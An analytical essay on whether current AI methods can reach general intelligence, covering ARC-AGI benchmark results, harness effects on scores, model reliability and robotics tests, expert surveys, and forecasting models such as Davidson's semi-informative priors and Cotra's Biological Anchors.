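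In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested how far a system could get without a neural network. Their program, AlexNot, searches for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. It prefers the candidate that takes the fewest bits to write down, counting both the program and a list of its mistakes. A 60-bit program that makes no mistakes would beat a 30-bit program whose mistakes take another 50 bits to list. The search repeatedly modifies the best candidates, and hand-written pattern-matchers suggest promising changes. AlexNot is a symbolic system like Cyc, but it finds its own rules.

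AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public puzzles, or 16 out of 120, for $0.000035 each. NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, scored 24% on private puzzles for $0.20 each, more than 5,000 times as much. Case and Danger combined the two systems and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

Other teams combined the methods by having a language model write the programs. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes one such system, from the company Poetiq. The model writes code for each puzzle, and the system runs it, checks it against the examples and corrects errors. ARC Prize found in 2025 that this raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31.

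Results improved rapidly in 2026. IntuitionLabs reports a score of 69–75% for the language model Claude Opus 4.6. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four contest teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model, used open-source AI with no internet access. A network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69%.

| System | Kind | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
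|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Symbolic | 13.3% (public puzzles) | $0.000035 |
| NVARC, 2025 | Network | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| AlexNot with NVARC | Hybrid | 31.5% | Within contest budget |
| 76-million-weight network, 2026 | Network | 35.7% | Within contest budget |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 2025 | Language model | 31% | $0.81 |
| Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro, 2025 | Hybrid | 54% | About $31 |
| Fields Model, 2026 | Contest system built on open-source AI | 91.3% | Within contest budget |

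ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the contest budget as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences between them mean little.

AlexNot's result is impressive for the price and shows that symbolic programs can deal with some new problems. But more money might not improve the result much, because a search for longer programs runs into the combinatorial explosion. Case and Danger themselves don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. Combining neural networks with symbolic programs isn't enough by itself either, since Joffe and Eliasmith's hybrid solved only 3% of the evaluation puzzles in the easier 2019 version. The gains from combining them depend heavily on how well the network comes up with candidates for the symbolic part to test.

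### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around a model

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all the games, but the best AI scores were below 1% at launch. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

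ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Faisal gives the newer scores.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
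| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. The adapter lets the model keep its own reasoning but contains no rules for playing the games. A person who forgot most of their thoughts after every move would also play badly. Even with the standard harness, scores rose from below 1% to 81.2% in nine months as networks improved. The gap doesn't support Marcus either, because the adapter helped so much without adding any symbolic knowledge.

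The way Astra played is better evidence for symbols. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the game's state and plan its moves. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person. So an explicit symbolic model of the game was apparently useful, much as Newell and Simon would have expected, but the network built it during play. In some contest entries, people wrote the symbolic parts by hand. ARC Prize describes one with a rule to prefer clicking on small, rare-coloured shapes that look like buttons. That is a reasonable guess about many games, but it would not help in a game without buttons.

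Running the full test on Astra cost about $26,000 with the standard harness and $19,000 with the adapter. At Astra's medium reasoning setting, the standard test cost $48,000 and the score was only 38.6%, because the model took more actions to get through each game. ARC Prize defines general AI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Astra meets the efficiency part of this definition when efficiency is measured by actions in these games, but not clearly when it is measured by money or training data.

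### Guessing and uneven skill

Language models still often guess when they don't know a fact. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, found that of the questions GPT-6.2 Astra failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59% and declined the rest ("OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index", November 2026). The 59% excludes questions the model got right, so its share of wrong answers overall is lower. At the same rate, a model that answered 70% of all questions correctly would get about 18% wrong (0.3 × 0.59) and decline the other 12%.

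Such guessing varies too much between neural networks to be a basic flaw of them, as people often describe it. In October the firm's "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1" gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. All three are large trained networks, so the difference must come largely from how developers train them and what they reward. The problem therefore looks more like one of technique than a barrier.

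Reliability is also a problem on work that models can usually do. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test on real spreadsheets and reports in which Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, Astra would be right about 91% of the time on any one attempt (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62). A company that used such a model a thousand times a day would have to check for about 90 mistakes a day, even though someone who used it once might find it excellent.

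Networks are also much weaker where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that the model can solve extremely hard problems yet misjudge what the user wanted. This pattern poses a problem for the simplest version of the prerequisites explanation. If progress depends on automatic checking, more computing power alone may not bring the same gains in judgement, and developers would need another source of feedback.

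The largest gaps are in physical tasks. In a November 2026 test, nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot, while a separate program kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. It could play a toy piano, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models put away five dishes in total. They were especially bad at grasping, and whenever they succeeded in putting a box on a shelf, they did it by pressing the box between the robot's palms.

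These failures fit LeCun's view that models trained mainly on text lack an understanding of the physical world, but part of the problem is the control tools. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, Astra stood three bottles upright in five out of ten attempts. Researchers then gave it better control tools, which they had developed with OpenAI's coding agent. The same model succeeded every time, the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four, and the cost per attempt fell from $164 to $13. It would be worth repeating the laundry test with better control tools before attributing the failures to the network.

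### What a benchmark score can show

A high score can refute a claim that networks are unable to do something. Nobody can now claim that trained networks can't find the rules of an unfamiliar game or contribute an original idea to a major proof. But a high score can't show that a system has general intelligence, because that depends on tasks the benchmark leaves out. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on it as the first general AI. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize's organisers said a perfect score on their games wouldn't prove this, because the games are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect. Case and Danger compare the original ARC-AGI to MNIST, which was a useful first test of machine vision but far from a complete one.

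A score also means little unless we know how the system was built. Unizen AI, a Swedish company, announced in November 2026 that its programs had scored 79.86 out of 100 on the public version of ASI-Bench, a set of 60 scientific research tasks. They beat all 18 combinations of models and agents in the benchmark's paper and cost about 20 cents to run on a laptop. But the company had built a separate model for each task, and the programs didn't read the instructions. Like XCON, they did a specified job well and cheaply, and most of the intelligence came from the people who prepared them. A frontier model with a lower score on the same test can attempt a new task without anyone rebuilding it.

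Changes in scores over time are more informative than any single score. If a barrier existed, networks should keep failing some test that people pass easily, even as the networks grow. ARC-AGI looked like such a test for several years, but networks and hybrids have now passed each version in turn, the latest within six months. Household tasks such as laundry are a better candidate in late 2026, although researchers have only begun to test language models on them.

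Invention is another. The Russian academician Alexei Khokhlov points out in Nakanune.ru that AI has so far solved problems that people posed, and that nobody knows whether it can formulate important new ones. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. ARC Prize has therefore named a missing ability before anyone has tested for it, which a fair test of the missing-method explanation requires.

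## What experts believe and what the long failure implies

People who doubt that current methods will lead to general AI often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), in which 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Fortune (2025) remarked that most academics in the field appeared to be on LeCun's side.

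### The AAAI survey

Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president, picked 24 experienced researchers to write a report on the future of the field, and the society also surveyed its wider community. Of the 475 people who replied, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19%, or about 90 people, in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and more than half came from North America. Probably few of the corporate researchers worked at the handful of laboratories that train the largest models. People at those laboratories know the most about unreleased systems, but they also have the most to gain from optimism.

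Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots, where AAAI warns about self-selection. The 76% is therefore a share of the respondents who chose to answer about AGI, and there may be far fewer than 475 of them.

A bigger problem is that the question's wording lets people with different views give the same answer. Someone who believes in a barrier, or who thinks that AI needs world models, would answer "very unlikely". But someone who thinks that networks need just one more modest technique, on the scale of ReLUs or better starting weights, could also give that answer while fully agreeing with Hinton about the past. We can't tell from the 76% how many respondents held each view. The report's chapter on robots suggests that there may be no barrier, since it states that there seem so far to be no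 intrinsic obstacles to human-level embodied agents.

AAAI asked about symbolic methods separately. Of those who answered, 61.8% thought symbolic techniques must make up at least half of any system with human-level reasoning, including 24.8% who put the minimum at three quarters or more. The other 38.2% put it at a quarter or less. It is hard to tell how strongly these answers support hybrids, because "half" could mean different things. One could call Claude with Lean 5% symbolic, because the network does nearly all the arithmetic, or 95% symbolic, because Lean does all the checking. The respondents were also mostly specialists, as 79% said reasoning was relevant to their own research.

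Since March 2025, METR's time horizons have lengthened greatly and AI systems have proved famous theorems. Most researchers still don't think that general AI exists, so these results don't refute the 76%. But they make the answer out of date as a judgement of "current approaches", because reasoning models were only about six months old when AAAI published its report.

### Later surveys

In October 2026 Cybernews put a clearer question to 103 researchers who had published on AI or contributed to papers about it, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports their answers. Of these researchers, 52.4% said that general AI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said that current methods are enough and 26.2% said that they might be. Only four people (3.9%) said that nobody can build it. A narrow majority therefore supported the missing-method explanation,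 and almost none supported the barrier explanation.

With 103 respondents, chance alone could move the 52.4% by about ten percentage points either way. The drop from 76% also doesn't show that experts changed their minds, because different people answered a different question.

By Playtech's figures, 68 of the 103 people who answered Cybernews's questions thought that general AI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 54 thought that it needed a breakthrough. Those numbers add up to 122, so at least 19 people must have said both. People can therefore believe that something essential is missing without expecting a long wait.

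The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey from April and May 2026 that used a much stricter definition. The system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. In the Cybernews survey, 22.3% said that general AI was already here. Part of the difference must come from the definition, because Cybernews required only the level of a well-trained person on a broad range of intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones.

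Small changes in a survey's wording can move forecasts by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116, even though machines that can do every task can surely do every occupation. Forecasts this sensitive to wording are a poor basis for choosing between explanations of the delay.

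Experts have also done rather badly on questions that have since been settled. In 2025, a quarter of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 30% or less. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026. The institute also asked experts to predict the longest software task that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and the median answer was 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

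*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they predicted within six months tended to take between six and 18. Todd had argued in 2025 that general AI might well arrive by 2030, so the result favours his earlier view, though he says his own forecasts were also too slow. A good record over 18 months also doesn't prove that anyone can forecast general AI, which is a different kind of question from next year's test scores.

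### What four prominent critics think is missing

The surveys reveal little about respondents' reasons, so the arguments of individual researchers are more useful. LeCun, Sutton, Sutskever and Chollet all helped build modern AI, and each has said what he thinks language models lack.

**LeCun** has not softened his view. In October 2026 he said in Seoul that the next breakthrough will come from world models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He accepts that language models are excellent at programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but says that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is limited, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. If a network has to predict video of a car driving past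 a tree, much of its computation will go into the leaves, which move unpredictably.

His remedy is to turn each scene into a fairly short list of numbers that records the car but not the leaves, and to train the network to predict the next list instead of the next picture. But the network could turn every scene into the same list, which would make its predictions perfect and useless, so the training has to prevent that. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that his company, AMI, raised $1.03 billion to build such systems but gave no date for the first one.

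LeCun's favourite evidence is that any teenager can learn to drive in a few hours, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. A few hours is optimistic, since one learner in Florida, writing in Transformer, had to log 50 supervised hours. The teenager has also spent 16 years or more watching things move and handling them, which is how LeCun thinks people get their world models. So the comparison shows that today's systems lack some knowledge of the physical world, but it leaves open whether they need a new design to get it or only much more video and practice.

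**Sutton** thinks that language models learn from the wrong thing, although his essay "The Bitter Lesson" might seem to support them. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what will happen. "Welcome to the Era of Experience", which he wrote that year with David Silver, a leader of the AlphaGo project, proposes agents that learn over months or years from the results of their own actions. A health adviser, for example, could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep instead of from people's ratings of its advice.

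Reasoning models go some way towards this, but they practise mostly on tasks that a program can check, and they stop learning when training ends. Sutton's proposal would therefore fit the uneven skills of current systems quite well. But nobody has shown that learning from slow, noisy signals such as a user's sleep can produce general abilities.

**Sutskever** once attributed the delay before 2012 to a lack of data, computing power and conviction. He now sounds more like LeCun when he talks about the future. Transformer quotes a November 2025 interview in which he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said that it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He also said in the interview that models generalise far worse than people do. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and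 wins every contest, but will probably have a less impressive career than a talented student who practised for 100 hours.

Sutskever doesn't believe in a barrier, and TechRadar's *Quote of the day* quotes his prediction that AI will one day do everything people can. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $7 billion and published almost nothing about its methods. In August 2026 Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported speculation that its first model updates its own weights while it reads a document. That would be a major advance if it worked without damaging what the model already knew, but the report relied on an investor and unnamed experts, so it is weak evidence that anyone has solved the problem.

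Chollet objects to how people measure progress in AI. In a 2019 paper, he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. By this definition, teaching a system a skill with millions of training examples doesn't make it more intelligent. He thinks current methods can't combine familiar pieces into a new program to solve a new problem, and he favours using neural networks to guide a search through possible programs.

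In 2024 Chollet said that the industry's focus on language models had set general AI back by five to ten years. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, notes that the remark was circulating again in 2026. But at the end of 2024 Chollet himself described a reasoning model's results on ARC-AGI as a real advance in adapting to new tasks, and AI systems have since passed all three versions of his test. He can reasonably reply that models which reason at length aren't the ones he criticised, though this also shows that a method missing from AI systems can become part of the current approach within a year.

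None of the four wants to return to handwritten rules, and none argues that there is a barrier to general AI. They disagree about the solution, so we can't count their combined authority as support for one theory. But LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever agree that a general system should keep learning after its training ends. Because they reach this conclusion from different theories, continued learning is probably the best-supported candidate for an ability that current systems lack.

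### People who expect current methods to suffice

OpenAI's Greg Brockman thinks the argument is over. "It is going to go to AGI", he said of the company's text models in his interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. OpenAI acted on this belief in spring 2026, when it dropped video generation to save computing power for its assistant and coding agent. Since it gave up a product, OpenAI presumably means what it says, although it could have made the same choice for commercial reasons.

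Some experts have changed their positions quickly. Fortune (2026) grouped Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, with LeCun in January because Hassabis had called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AI. In October he expected general AI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's "'It's Soon'". He has also proposed an unusually good test: training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. Success would answer Byrnes's objection that language models have only learned from a civilisation that had already made its discoveries.

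Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now makes forecasts, revised his forecasts twice within a few months. According to Voss's January 2026 article, he moved his median date for general AI later, to 2034. But in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo's median date went from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the point when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones.

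By November, in a conversation that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he put the chance that AI would surpass every human expert in competence before 2029 at over 50%. His opponent, Ege Erdil, put it at about 20%, and his median estimate for when all work would be automated was 2040. Erdil also predicted that by next year AI will control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If he is right, household tasks will soon no longer be a likely barrier to general AI.

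Financial interest does not help to decide who is right, because both sides have it. The optimists' companies need investors, and Fortune points out that their predictions help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending. But LeCun and Sutskever have together raised about $8 billion on the opposite prediction.

### Counting the years of failure

One can also set theories aside and treat the delay as a statistical record, as Tom Davidson did in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, written for Open Philanthropy in 2021. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation when AI research began in 1956. Each year this person learns how many researchers and how much computing power the field has, and that general AI hasn't arrived. Davidson asks how likely the person should think it is that general AI will arrive by a given date. He defines general AI as a program that can do virtually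 any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

The simplest answer comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is how often it has risen before. His rule is:

chance of success on the next trial = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

If each year is a trial and building general AI is a success, the rule implies that, before the first year, the person in isolation should have given general AI a 50% chance of arriving by 1957, which is absurd. Davidson points out that the rule would give the same probability for building a ladder to the moon or touching a goat.

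He therefore let the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year, depend on how hard the goal looks. The calculation starts with a spread of beliefs about the unknown yearly chance, called a Beta(1, b) distribution, whose average is 1/(b + 1). Laplace's rule is the case b = 1. With b = 299, the first-trial probability is 1/300. The chance of failing in the first year is b/(b + 1), the chance of then failing in the second is (b + 1)/(b + 2), and so on. When we multiply these together, nearly everything cancels, which leaves a simple formula for the chance of success within the next m years after n years of failure:

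m / (b + n + m)

By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years of failure, and 2036 was 16 years away. The formula gives 16 / (299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or about 4%. Laplace's rule would give 16/81, or about 20%.

In the first case, the 64 failures only lower the chance for the next year from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Someone who expected general AI to be very hard shouldn't be much more pessimistic after six decades without it, because that is roughly what they expected. With Laplace's rule, the same record lowers the chance from 1 in 2 to 1 in 66. The long failure should mainly make people more pessimistic if they thought the problem was easy, as some of the field's founders did.

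The forecast then depends on the first-trial probability, which Davidson had to estimate by analogy. He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to develop, for which he thought at least a 5% chance of success in the first 50 years was reasonable. That corresponds to b = 950 and gives about a 1.6% chance by 2036. He gave less weight to technologies that transformed all of society, because he counted only two in 10,000 years, farming and the Industrial Revolution. He gave the least weight to famous mathematical conjectures. He admitted that other people would choose differently.

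Davidson also tried counting effort instead of years. If a trial is a fixed percentage increase in all the research done so far, a year in which the field grows quickly contains more trials. AI research was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4% for a typical field, so one year of it counts as about 2.7 ordinary years (ln 1.11 / ln 1.04). In a simplified version with 11% growth throughout, the 64 past years become 170 and the next 16 become 43. The formula then gives 43 / (299 + 170 + 43), or about 8%, which matches his central estimate. These are his results for general AI by 2036:

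| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of typical research | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| An increase in research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| An increase in computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Weighted average, with some weight on impossibility | 1% | 8% | 18% |

The final 8% is now mainly of historical interest. Davidson deliberately left out how good AI systems were and how fast they were improving. Applied at the end of 2026, after 70 failed years and with ten to go, the first version of the formula lowers the chance of general AI by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%. Almost everyone who looked at actual AI systems over the same period raised their estimates.

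The more basic objection is that the years weren't equal trials. Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. It would be silly to expect it to fall down after about another month, because we know other things about buildings. We also know that a researcher in 1965 had no chance of training a large language model, however clever the idea. Counting computation instead of years is an improvement, but it still assumes that each equal percentage increase in computation has the same chance of success. If general AI needs a minimum amount of computation, every attempt below that amount is certain to fail.

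### An illustration with Bayes' rule

A calculation with invented numbers makes this clearer. Suppose that in 1956 somebody gives equal weight to three hypotheses: that there is a barrier, that general AI needs more computing power than anybody will have before 2012, and that general AI has a constant 2% chance of arriving each year. To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply each starting weight by the probability of what happened under that hypothesis, then scale the results to add up to 100%.

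| Hypothesis | Starting weight | Chance of failure from 1956 to 2012 | Weight in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 33.3% | 100% | 43% |
| Threshold not yet reached | 33.3% | 100% | 43% |
| Constant 2% a year | 33.3% | 32% (0.98⁵⁶) | 14% |

The early failures are evidence against the constant-chance hypothesis, but they can't distinguish between the other two, because both imply that early attempts were certain to fail. Only results from after the threshold can do that.

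A constant yearly chance is a fair model of the missing-method explanation if the missing idea could turn up at any time. The table seems to count against that explanation only because it uses a fairly high chance of 2% a year. With a chance of 0.3% a year, the probability of failure until 2012 would have been 85%, and the third hypothesis would have kept 30% of the weight. The long delay is therefore evidence against a missing idea that is easy to find, but it hardly counts against a difficult one.

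Suppose that computing power passes the threshold and that general AI then has a 20% chance of arriving each year. After five more years without it, the barrier would have 62% of the weight, the threshold 20% and the constant chance 18%. Recent failures can therefore be far more informative than old ones. We can also update before general AI arrives. If networks pass a test that they had an 80% chance of passing on the threshold hypothesis and a 10% chance on the barrier hypothesis, the odds of the threshold against the barrier rise eightfold. This works only if supporters of a barrier say beforehand what networks will fail at, and supporters of a threshold say where the threshold is.

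### The Biological Anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, did propose thresholds. Her 2020 report, known as Biological Anchors, used quantities from biology to guess how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The lowest anchor was the computation a brain does while a person grows up, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. Estimates for training a network about as large as a brain fell in between, at roughly 10³⁰ to 10³⁶. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and forecast when someone could afford that much computation, with a median date of about 2050.

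Cotra's forecasts about computing power were close. She expected a developer to spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025, which at the prices she assumed would buy about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released that year, took about 5 × 10²⁶. Her original median date now looks late to many people, including Cotra, who moved it to 2040 in 2022. In "What Happened With Bio Anchors?" (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that such good premises led to a date that seems so far off mainly because algorithms improved much faster than she assumed.

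A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that in 2025 transformative AI would take 10³³ operations and a developer can afford 4 × 10²⁶, a gap of about 21 doublings. Cotra assumed that computing per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, spending every two years, and algorithmic efficiency every two to three years. Those rates add up to about 1.3 doublings a year, which closes the gap in 2041. If efficiency instead doubles every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the total rises to 2.4 doublings a year and the gap closes in about 2034. Even if efficiency improved at half that rate, the date would come forward by several years.

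We can't yet say that 2050 was wrong, because general AI hasn't arrived. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey still gives 2050 as the date for general AI if it comes this century. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, criticized the anchors in 2021, arguing that brains, evolution and engineers use computation in such different ways that the amount one of them needs is a poor guide to the amount the others need.

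GPT-4 passed the lowest anchor without being a general AI. Reaching the highest anchor would take about 20 more years even if training compute kept growing fivefold every year. Unless people who believe in thresholds commit to one anchor in advance, they could therefore explain another two decades of failure by moving up to the next one.
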